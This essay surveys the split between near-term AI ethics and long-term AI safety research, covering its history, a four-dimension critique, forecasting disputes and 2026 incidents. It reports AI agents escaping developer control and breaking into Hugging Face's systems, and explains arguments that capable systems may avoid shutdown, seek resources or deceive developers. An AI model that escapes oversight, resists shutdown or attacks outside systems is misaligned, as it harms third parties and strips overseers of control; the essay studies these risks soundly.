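# Near-term and long-term research in AI ethics and society: what the distinction means and whether it is useful

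## Where the near-term and long-term labels come from

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and society often divide the issues into near-term and long-term. Near-term issues are problems, such as biased decisions, surveillance and job losses, that AI already causes or is about to cause, usually through systems in use today. Long-term issues are problems that researchers expect from much more advanced AI, or problems whose consequences would last a very long time, and authors differ on which of these they mean. The most extreme example is human extinction. The labels also came to name two groups, who have argued for years, at times bitterly, over which issues deserve attention.

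Two projects from 2016 illustrate near-term and long-term research. In May, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined software that many judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) reports that the software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. The paper also mentions a Google proposal for a "red button" that researchers could press if an AI system seemed to be getting out of control, and cites technical work on the idea by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau. Such a button is hard to build because a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions that reduce them. Armstrong and Orseau looked for training methods that would prevent this. ProPublica studied a product already used in courtrooms, while Armstrong and Orseau were preparing for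 systems capable enough to resist a shutdown, which nobody had built in 2016.

### A division of labour, 2008 to 2014

The distinction between near-term and long-term research predates the debate about it. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, convened a panel of leading AI researchers to discuss the effects of their work on society. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), a report by the panel's chairs, describes three subgroups. One discussed popular fears about long-term outcomes, including an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Another, on "Shorter-Term Challenges", discussed privacy, malware that learns about its victims, and the transfer of control between people and machines. The third covered law and ethics. The panellists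 were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and the long-term subgroup suggested telling the public about this scepticism. It also suggested a "re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges". By 2009, then, the labels already implied a ranking, at least among computer scientists, who treated short-term work as more serious.

The history in Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) helps to explain this ranking. Early AI researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long, and Good warned in 1965 of an intelligence explosion. When the predictions failed, the field went through a lean period, the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow systems that do one kind of task. Talking about machines with general abilities could now damage a researcher's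 reputation. Such a machine is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary; 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes it as a system "that could do most or all of the tasks humans could do".

AI researchers' attitudes shifted within about five years of the panel. Selman, in a set of lecture slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, describes a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers" and attributes it mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. His co-chair, Horvitz (2014), announced a century-long programme at Stanford University in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Near-term and long-term concerns were still treated as parts of the same work at that point, and the eighteen topics he proposed included privacy, democracy, warfare and the loss of control over AI systems. Horvitz thought delays in putting useful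 AI to work would probably outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced, but he wanted the programme to study those concerns "over the short- and longer-terms".

### *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems that far exceed human intelligence. He argued that such a system could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Baum, the book's sober tone and celebrities' public comments led to a burst of serious attention to long-term AI. Advances in AI during those years, driven by deep learning, had also made the bolder projections seem less far-fetched.

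Part of the disagreement that followed was about ethics. According to Baum, many people on the long-term side reason that if all human lives count equally, this arguably includes future lives. Since there could be many more future lives than present ones, they conclude that effects on the distant future matter enormously. Advanced AI might have such effects, so they think it deserves attention even if its arrival is improbable or centuries away. Philosophers now use the name longtermism for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Baum concedes that the view can seem harsh. It gives racial bias in criminal sentencing a lower priority because the effect on humanity's long-run course may be small, even though the same principle of equality is what makes racial bias wrong. Not everyone who worried about advanced AI reasoned this way, since people who expect dangerous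 systems within their own lifetimes have reason to worry without considering future generations.

The two sides were already clashing in person by 2015. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?*, a September 2023 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, Berkeley professor Steven Weber recalls a meeting on the sidelines of a conference on Google's campus where he almost expected a fistfight. One side wanted to discuss present harms such as bias. The other replied that with humanity's future at stake, nobody should worry about a quarter-point difference in a mortgage rate.

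In 2016 "near term" became something of a slogan. The White House ran a series of workshops on AI that year, and the one in New York on July 7 had the phrase in its title, as shown by the heading of *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), a speech about jobs that the president's chief economist gave there. According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, a hundred experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. In June, Crawford had already called the warnings about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*.

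In her article with Calo, Crawford complained more specifically that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI systems without agreed methods for assessing their sustained effects on the people subject to them. Crawford and Calo asked funders to pay for what they called social-systems analysis. In Chicago, for example, the police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a study found that this made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would examine the history of the police data behind the algorithm, consult the neighbourhoods concerned, and ask whether the police applied similar techniques to misconduct by their own officers.

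The government's view of the timing was closer to theirs than to Bostrom's. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), President Obama's science advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within twenty years. Obama himself, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), told his national security team to worry more about near-term security concerns. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the older organisations working on the control of advanced AI.)

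### Definitions, 2017 to 2020

People had been using the labels for years with little effort to define them. Miles Brundage defined them in his 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, using "short-term" instead of "near-term". Short-term AI policy deals with "issues society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars, relatively small-scale displacement of workers, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy deals with issues that will appear, or become far more serious, only once AI is much more advanced than the systems of 2017, especially if progress is fast. He expected these issues to have very long-lasting consequences. His examples were AI safety risks and geopolitical instability around human-level AI.

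Brundage called his own distinction "not very solid", because the supposedly long-term issues might arrive sooner than many people expected, and the worst economic effects of AI might take longer to appear than the safety problems. He still kept it as a useful preliminary. His guide, written for 80,000 Hours as career advice, favoured long-term work because he thought the stakes were larger and estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. That figure is an insider's guess, not based on a count, but his list of places doing long-term work had only eight entries, and he described it as nearly comprehensive.

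Brundage's list of organisations doing long-term work included the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (Brundage's employer), two centres at Cambridge, and Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. For short-term work Brundage named far more places, from the research institute Data & Society and the Alan Turing Institute to McKinsey and the Federal Aviation Administration. DeepMind, OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, appear under both headings, so even then some organisations did not fit on one side. The two sides differed a little more clearly by discipline. Computer scientists worked on both, but Baum observed that the long-term side drew a disproportionate number of philosophers and cosmologists. For short-term work, Crawford and Calo wanted philosophers alongside lawyers, sociologists,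 anthropologists and scholars of science and technology.

Baum called the groups "presentists", who hold that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI", and "futurists", who hold that it should go to "the potential for radically transformative long-term AI". He warned that this was a generalisation and that some experts accept both claims. His groups are also broader than the two sides of the public quarrel. The presentists include most AI researchers, many of whom just want to work on real systems and think the social consequences are other people's responsibility. The futurists include people whose main ambition is to build AGI, whatever they think about its risks. This puts Crawford in the same group as engineers who have no interest in her subject, which is one reason Baum, who wanted to reconcile the factions, proposed a different dividing line.

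By 2019 the idea that there were two groups was common enough for researchers to write papers correcting it. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". They wrote "seemingly" because they thought the issues were connected. They called the members "short-termists" and "long-termists". The second term can be confusing, because they used it for anyone who works on the longer-term issues, whether or not that person accepts longtermism as an ethical view. A year later, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) objected to the prominence of the distinction because it conflates four separate differences between research priorities. One worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the other at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so this criticism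 came from people close to the long-term side.

### From time labels to "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Two names based on subject matter, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", have since partly replaced the time labels. In the current debate, "AI ethics" means the research community focused on fairness, accountability and present harm. "AI safety" means the community that tries to keep increasingly capable systems under control and to prevent catastrophe. Much of its technical work is called alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that agree with what people want.

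No single publication marks the change in labels, but it was well under way by 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had drawn attention to existential risk beyond what the Wall Street Journal's reporters called a fringe of philosophers and AI researchers. Their September 2023 article mentions near-term risks in passing, but it divides people into specialists in "AI ethics and fairness" and those who fear existential risk. The new names describe some of the work better. In the New York Times' *When the robot doesn’t see dark skin* (2018), Joy Buolamwini recalled that as a graduate student she had to put on a white mask before face-detection software would detect her face. Her complaint is about exclusion, and calling it "near-term" adds little.

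The distinction between "ethics" and "safety", though, differs from the one between near-term and long-term. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone used "AI ethics and society" for the entire field, including the risk of human extinction. When Obama's advisers wrote about AI safety in 2016, one major challenge they had in mind was how a system such as a self-driving car would handle the move from the laboratory to the open world, which is a near-term issue by any definition. Baum's presentist engineers belong to neither the ethics community nor the safety community. The AI ethics community also worries about the concentration of power in technology companies, which could last for generations.

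The boundary has also moved over time, much as Brundage said it might. In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone onto the internet without permission and done things nobody had approved. In OpenAI's case, swarms of agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. People regained control, so this was not the catastrophe that those concerned with long-term issues had feared. But in 2017, AI systems slipping out of their developers' control was a standard example of a long-term issue, and researchers can now study real cases of it.

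### The camps in 2026

Those incidents come from a guide to the debate that NPR, the American public radio network, produced in September 2026 and that ran on Texas Public Radio as *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Its reporters describe several factions and reject the picture of two opposing sides. One faction is the AI ethics camp, whose best-known voice is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Some of its members still make the charge of distraction that Crawford made ten years earlier. The reporters divide the old long-term side into two factions. "Safetyists", such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, do research and campaign for regulation. Effective altruists belong to a movement that began with global poverty and now gives much of its attention to existential risk and future generations; according to the guide, they mostly provide the money. This division is hard to maintain, because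 the guide's own examples of effective altruists include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is not a funder.

The other factions have no real counterpart in the accounts from 2017 to 2020. One view treats AI as a "normal technology" and rejects both utopian and dystopian stories. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible, and the "tech right" adds that the United States must beat China to it. Earlier authors were mapping researchers, so they had little reason to include these last two groups, which are defined by their positions on how fast AI should advance and whether governments should regulate it. On the populist right, people such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, object to AI because of job losses, child safety and the political power of technology companies. In September Bannon joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference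 in Washington to demand significant restrictions on AI development. Sanders wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to slow development and cut China off from American AI.

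## Four different things the labels combine

Prunkl and Whittlestone objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four different questions. Two researchers who disagree about which kind of issue to work on may disagree about whether to focus on the AI systems in use today or on far more advanced ones (capabilities), how far into the future to trace the effects (impacts), how much speculation to allow (certainty), or whether the largest harms should come first (extremity).

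### The four dimensions

Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Researchers at the near end of this dimension study existing systems, such as the software that scores defendants in American courts, while those at the far end study systems much more advanced than any that exist. Impacts are the effects on people and society, and researchers can focus on immediate effects or on those much further into the future. Certainty is how much is known about a problem. Some people prefer problems that they understand fairly well, and others are willing to take on speculative ones. Extremity is the scale of the harm. Researchers can study harms of every size or give priority to those that may be particularly large.

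Each dimension is a spectrum. AI could become much more capable without coming close to AGI, and Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to ask which of these intermediate advances would do the most harm or good. The dimensions also overlap somewhat, since studying the largest possible harms probably requires some speculation. This overlap helps explain why people found two labels good enough for so long. A typical near-term issue comes from current systems, has mostly immediate consequences and is fairly well understood, while a typical long-term issue is distant, uncertain and enormous. The labels fit poorly when an issue is near on one dimension and far on another.

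Capabilities and impacts both concern time, so they are competing interpretations of "near-term". Certainty and extremity better describe people's motives. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that prioritizes risks from advanced AI, appealed to extremity when it explained that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments "that would affect more people and more deeply". The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot there, he said, so how can anyone "productively worry about this problem now"? Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between these two motives causes much of the division between the communities, though they add that moral views matter too.

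### Definitions that change dimension halfway

Prunkl and Whittlestone sorted other authors' definitions into a table, with a row for each dimension. Several authors define "near-term" on one dimension and "long-term" on another. In the clearest case, Brundage defines short-term issues by when their effects occur, as the ones society is dealing with today, but defines long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise, or become much worse, once AI is far more advanced.

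His two categories therefore leave gaps and also overlap. If a current system slowly changes how people behave, and the change becomes a problem only in 2040, the issue fits neither category, because society is not grappling with it today and it does not depend on more advanced AI. If a far more advanced system appears next year and causes trouble immediately, the issue soon fits both.

Edward Parson and three co-authors also switch dimensions, from timing to extremity. In a 2019 essay, they describe near-term work as dealing with applications that exist or soon will, and that "interact with existing legal, political, or social concerns". They place the existential risks of extreme advances at the other end. Baum is more consistent, since he separates his presentists and futurists by the kind of AI they think deserves attention. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mix time with certainty on both sides,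 contrasting immediate challenges that have "fairly clear players and parameters" with longer-term concerns that are less certain.

The extremity row has an entry only under "long-term". None of these authors defined near-term issues as minor, but a reader who learns that long-term issues are the extreme ones could easily conclude that near-term issues are minor. A researcher who studies wrongful imprisonment would have good reason to resent that conclusion.

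People given the same label can also have different reasons for their focus. Prunkl and Whittlestone give several reasons why a group might concentrate on current applications of AI. Its members may think that people alive today come first, that advanced AI is very far off or too hard to predict, or that today's problems are as serious as any future ones. Different evidence bears on each of these reasons. If advanced AI turned out to be close, people who had ignored it because they thought it was distant would have to reconsider, while those who think today's problems are just as serious might not change their plans.

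### A plot with a neglected corner

Prunkl and Whittlestone show what the labels leave out by plotting research on two axes, with capabilities increasing from left to right and impacts running from immediate at the bottom to lasting at the top. They place the AI Now Institute's research in the bottom left corner, with work on the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI's research is mostly along the top, on lasting effects, but covers systems from the current to the very advanced. Research at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Whittlestone's employer, covers much more of the plot.

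They say that researchers have neglected the upper left quadrant, which covers the medium-term and long-term impacts of AI systems that exist now or will exist fairly soon. Someone who thinks in terms of two camps can easily miss this quadrant, because the technology belongs to one camp and the time horizon to the other. Their two examples are whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could lead to irreversible inequality, and how applications that depend on huge amounts of personal data will change what people expect to keep private.

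The claim of neglect is a judgement by two insiders, who give no count of papers or projects to support it. They say that most of their own research falls in this quadrant, and that they chose it because others had neglected it. Their judgement is still plausible. The University of Cambridge's undated essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar argument. It suggests that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together "lock in much more extreme global inequality than we see today".

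Not everyone will find these examples convincing, because people disagree about how long "long-term" is. Many longtermists have centuries or even millions of years in mind. It is hard to see how a biased algorithm, or a change in attitudes to personal data, would still have a substantial effect after a thousand years, and neither the Cambridge essay nor Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a mechanism. Someone with that horizon could say that researchers have left the quadrant nearly empty because very little belongs in it, while someone who means fifty years would find many important questions there. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention 5 to 10 years for the medium term but give no figure for the long term, so both sides could accept their plot and still disagree about how far into the future it extends.

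### Five issues on all four dimensions

The table below places five issues on the four dimensions. The placements are rough, illustrative judgements, not taken from Prunkl and Whittlestone, and specialists could reasonably change some of them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current systems | Immediate | High | Serious for the applicants, moderate for society | Near-term |
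| Lasting loss of privacy norms | Current systems | Decades, perhaps longer | High for the surveillance, low for the change in norms | Large, since it affects whole societies | Near-term |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Current and somewhat more advanced systems | Immediate | High for ordinary attacks, lower for attacks on power or water supplies | Anything from one company to a country | Either |
| Mass job loss | Probably more advanced systems than today's | Years to decades | Low to medium | Large | Either |
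| Loss of control over AI | Much more advanced systems, if the result is a catastrophe | Permanent in the worst case | Low | The largest possible | Long-term |

Biased hiring software is at or close to the near end of every column, and catastrophic loss of control is at the far end. A two-way split works well for both. People tend to explain the distinction with issues like these, which makes it look tidier than it is.

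Privacy usually counts as a near-term issue, and Brundage put "increasingly automated surveillance" on his short-term list. The label fits the technology, since the cameras and databases already exist, but it fits badly with the other three things the labels combine. If a generation grows up expecting companies and the police to watch it, that expectation could outlast every system now in use. An organisation that funds near-term work might pay for a study of the cameras but consider the future of privacy too speculative, and one that funds long-term work might reject both because the technology is too ordinary.

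Cyberattacks using AI would do immediate damage, but in 2017 the technology did not yet exist. Brundage asked that year how likely it was that AI systems would find weaknesses in computer systems cheaply, reliably and more skilfully than people, and what signs would show that this was about to happen. He left the question of likelihood open. The capabilities he asked about were in the future, but their impacts would resemble crimes that police were already investigating, though an attack on a country's electricity supply would be far more extreme than most problems called near-term.

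Job loss can be a near-term or a long-term issue depending on its scale, and Brundage put only small-scale job loss on his short-term list. An economist who studies how AI changes employment would therefore have to move from the near-term camp to the long-term one as job losses grew.

### Etzioni, Bostrom and the date of superintelligence

A public argument shows how much confusion the labels can cause. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He criticized Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and in particular the surveys Bostrom used as evidence about when machines might reach human-level intelligence.

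For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. The sample was a weak point. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who choose to work on AGI may well be more optimistic about it than their colleagues.

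Etzioni therefore asked a different group. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of significant work in the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and 25% said never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts regarded AI as a threat.

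The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. Bostrom had, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. The dates in the two surveys also agreed quite well, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach an even chance of human-level AI. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and then found that Etzioni had counted him among the unworried.

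Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that the dates were irrelevant to Bostrom's argument. Bostrom claimed that a superintelligent system could do unlimited harm, and that people should start working on the problem long before one exists. He had written that he was not claiming the world was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change because they are decades away. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

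In a brief published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and said that on the remaining differences "time will tell". He conceded more in an interview with Inverse, where he granted that malevolent AI was a legitimate concern for anyone looking 50 or 100 years ahead, though not an urgent one.

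Etzioni accepted that the risk might be real, and Bostrom accepted that it might be distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now. A survey about when superintelligence will arrive is not enough to settle that question, because the answer also depends on how long the preparation will take. If superintelligence is 40 years away and learning to control it takes 40 years, the work has to start immediately.

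Etzioni could have made a decent argument without any survey. If superintelligence is a century away, today's researchers may know so little about how it will work that most of their preparations will be useless. This is Ng's point about Mars, and the climate comparison does not refute it, since climate scientists can already measure what they are worried about. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the idea of two camps may have kept the two men from having this more useful discussion. It probably contributed, because the obvious reply to someone who calls a risk "long-term" is to dispute the date. A combative headline and the comparison with Trump probably also discouraged that discussion.

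### Whether four dimensions are the right number

Prunkl and Whittlestone want researchers to be specific when they use the labels, especially about whether they mean AI's capabilities or its impacts. They also ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They cite Dafoe's 2018 research agenda as a good example because it states its focus on extreme risks, although they would have liked him to explain why he chose it. They ask people to find out what motivates colleagues with other priorities, and suggest that conferences, workshops and journals make room for debate about these basic questions.

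On the ethics side, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed the paper. Its *Research summary* (2020), published a month after the conference where the paper appeared, called it "much needed" and praised its "concrete language and tools" for researchers to discuss each other's work. The summary also mistakenly replaces "race dynamics", which Prunkl and Whittlestone mention among the long-term issues, with "race relations". People in AI governance use "race dynamics" to mean a race between companies or countries to build advanced AI first. This may be only a slip, but it suggests that the two communities need more than a shared set of dimensions to understand each other.

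Four dimensions are too many for everyday use. Even if each had only two settings, there would be sixteen combinations, and nobody could organise a conference or name a research centre around that many. Prunkl and Whittlestone seem to realise this, because their plot uses only capabilities and impacts, and their first recommendation concentrates on the same two. A researcher who says "I study the lasting effects of current systems" gives most of the information that the labels lose. Researchers can address certainty and extremity in the introduction to a paper or in a grant application, where they have room to explain their reasons.

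Four dimensions may, however, be too few for analysis. The list omits tractability, meaning how much good the work can do, although Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss it and treat it as central to the argument between Etzioni and Bostrom. Two people could agree about where loss of control belongs on all four dimensions and still disagree about whether anyone could do useful work on it in 2016.

The impacts dimension also combines two questions, when an issue arises and how long its consequences last. Prunkl and Whittlestone count these separately in their first list of five things the labels mix up, but both seem to come under impacts in the final list of four. This does no harm for most purposes, but if AI caused human extinction next year, the effect would be both immediate and permanent, and it is not obvious where that belongs on the vertical axis. In 2020 few people had reason to ask about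 such a case, because most researchers expected the kind of AI that might have permanent effects to be decades away.

### How forecasts change what counts as long-term

Machine learning researchers expected a long wait. In a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, around the early 2060s, and a 10% chance within nine. In a late 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060.

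These forecasts were less reliable than the round numbers suggest. In the survey reported in 2017, respondents gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem to make full automation possible almost at once. Respondents from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and North Americans in 74. Still, hardly anyone's central estimate fell within the next decade, so a researcher in 2018 could call AGI a long-term issue with little risk of misleading anyone.

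By 2026 this was no longer a safe assumption. The earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which the group defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had previously assumed.

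In November the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human research team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, perhaps mostly because of AI. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. They also admit that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the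 chance of a speed-up this large below 4%. Such a large error is a reason to be wary of the model's next forecast, even if the error was on the cautious side.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, based on a panel of experts surveyed in the spring of 2026. This date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition is demanding, as Lee (2026) describes it in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"): AI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether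 the prediction came true.

These definitions explain part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, because white-collar work includes much more than programming. But AI that can do all white-collar work is at least as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, apart from the condition on cost. One group gives that milestone roughly even odds before 2028, while the other group's median is more than twenty years later, so they also disagree about when AI will have these abilities.

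Recent forecasting errors are evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that nearly everyone, himself included, expected it to be slower. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, did worse than AI experts. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have done this in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

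Todd also notes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, as most forecasters expected. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming may therefore be weaker evidence about the rest of the economy than it seems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable. That seems right. There is good reason to think the typical forecast made in 2018 put AGI too late, but much less reason to be confident in any particular year between 2027 and 2050.

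This uncertainty makes "long-term" an unstable label for anything that depends on advanced AI. By Brundage's definition, loss of control is a long-term issue because it requires AI much more advanced than today's. Lifland and colleagues expect such AI next year, so for them it is among the most urgent issues. A member of the expert panel who expects AGI in 2050 would say it is a generation away. Lifland's group and the panel member might have identical moral views and still label the issue differently.

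The definition also depends on when it is read. "Today" meant 2017 when Brundage wrote it, and every few years more of his long-term issues become short-term ones, even if nobody changes their mind. How long the consequences last does not depend on the date; extinction, for example, would be just as permanent in 2028 as in 2128. Anyone who wants a label that will still make sense in ten years would do better to describe how long the effects last and state separately when they expect the technology.

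### The break-in at Hugging Face

One of these issues changed categories in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to a September opinion column in the Financial Express, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, Meta disclosed a similar breach, and Google confirmed three more cases.

In his 2017 guide, Brundage raised most elements of this event as questions about the future. He asked about AI that finds security weaknesses, and he worried that a system might pursue an ordinary goal by illegal means. His example was a system told to make money that breaks the law in a way nobody could have foreseen during development and testing. He raised this problem when discussing AI systems with far broader scope than any that existed at the time.

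The break-in is now a near-term issue on all four dimensions. Existing systems carried it out, its effects were immediate, nobody disputes that it happened, and the damage was limited. In 2017, the same event would have been highly speculative and required capabilities that were still far off. Nine years of progress changed its position on those two dimensions, but not on the timing of its effects or the severity of the damage.

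The incident shows that AI agents can escape their developers' controls and attack outsiders, so failures of control are no longer purely hypothetical. It also weakens Ng's comparison with Mars, because researchers now have real failures to examine. But people regained control, and the incident does not show that AI systems could resist a determined effort to shut them down or do harm on a scale that threatens humanity. An extinction scenario needs both. The incident also does not show that people would regain control next time, against more capable systems. It is reasonable to take the risk of extinction somewhat more seriously after July 2026 than before, but how much more depends on the steps between a break-in and a catastrophe, and the incident provides little information about those.

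The public reactions suggest that few prominent people changed their minds. The Financial Express column reports that in September Hinton seemed to find it reasonable to put the chance of AI killing humans above 10%. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" and said there was "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030". Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, argued that people overstate concerns about AI and that the greater danger is a single company or government controlling it. Such control would also be a long-term impact if it lasted, and it might not require superintelligence.

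Huang's estimate of zero covers only the years up to 2030, while the column gives no date for Hinton's figure. A person could accept both numbers by believing that AI will not kill everyone in the next four years but might do so later. Huang clearly disagrees with Hinton about more than the date, but his number does not show this, just as Etzioni's survey could not show what Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about in 2016.

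## Reasons for treating the two as separate fields

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" may be muddled, but they can still point to a real difference. A researcher who audits hiring software and one who studies whether a future system might deceive its developers need different training and rely on different evidence. They also often have different moral or political reasons for choosing their work. People on both sides have cited these differences as reasons to keep the fields separate, though some of their arguments are much better than others.

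### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

Much near-term research draws on evidence from systems already in use. Researchers audit a deployed system or do fieldwork among the people affected by its decisions. When ProPublica studied the software that American judges rely on, for example, its reporters could compare the software's predictions with what defendants went on to do, and anyone who doubted the result could check the records.

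No superintelligence exists to audit, so the case for worrying about one rests mostly on argument. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) sets out the main steps: it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world; someone could build it fairly soon; and unless its developers take great care, its goals may conflict with human welfare, and it may put those goals first.

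Häggström argues that such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best design. He bases his view of the timing on forecasts and on comparisons between current AI and people. His argument for the danger relies on a theory that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side. He thinks this theory has held up well for more than a decade but does not claim that anyone has proved it.

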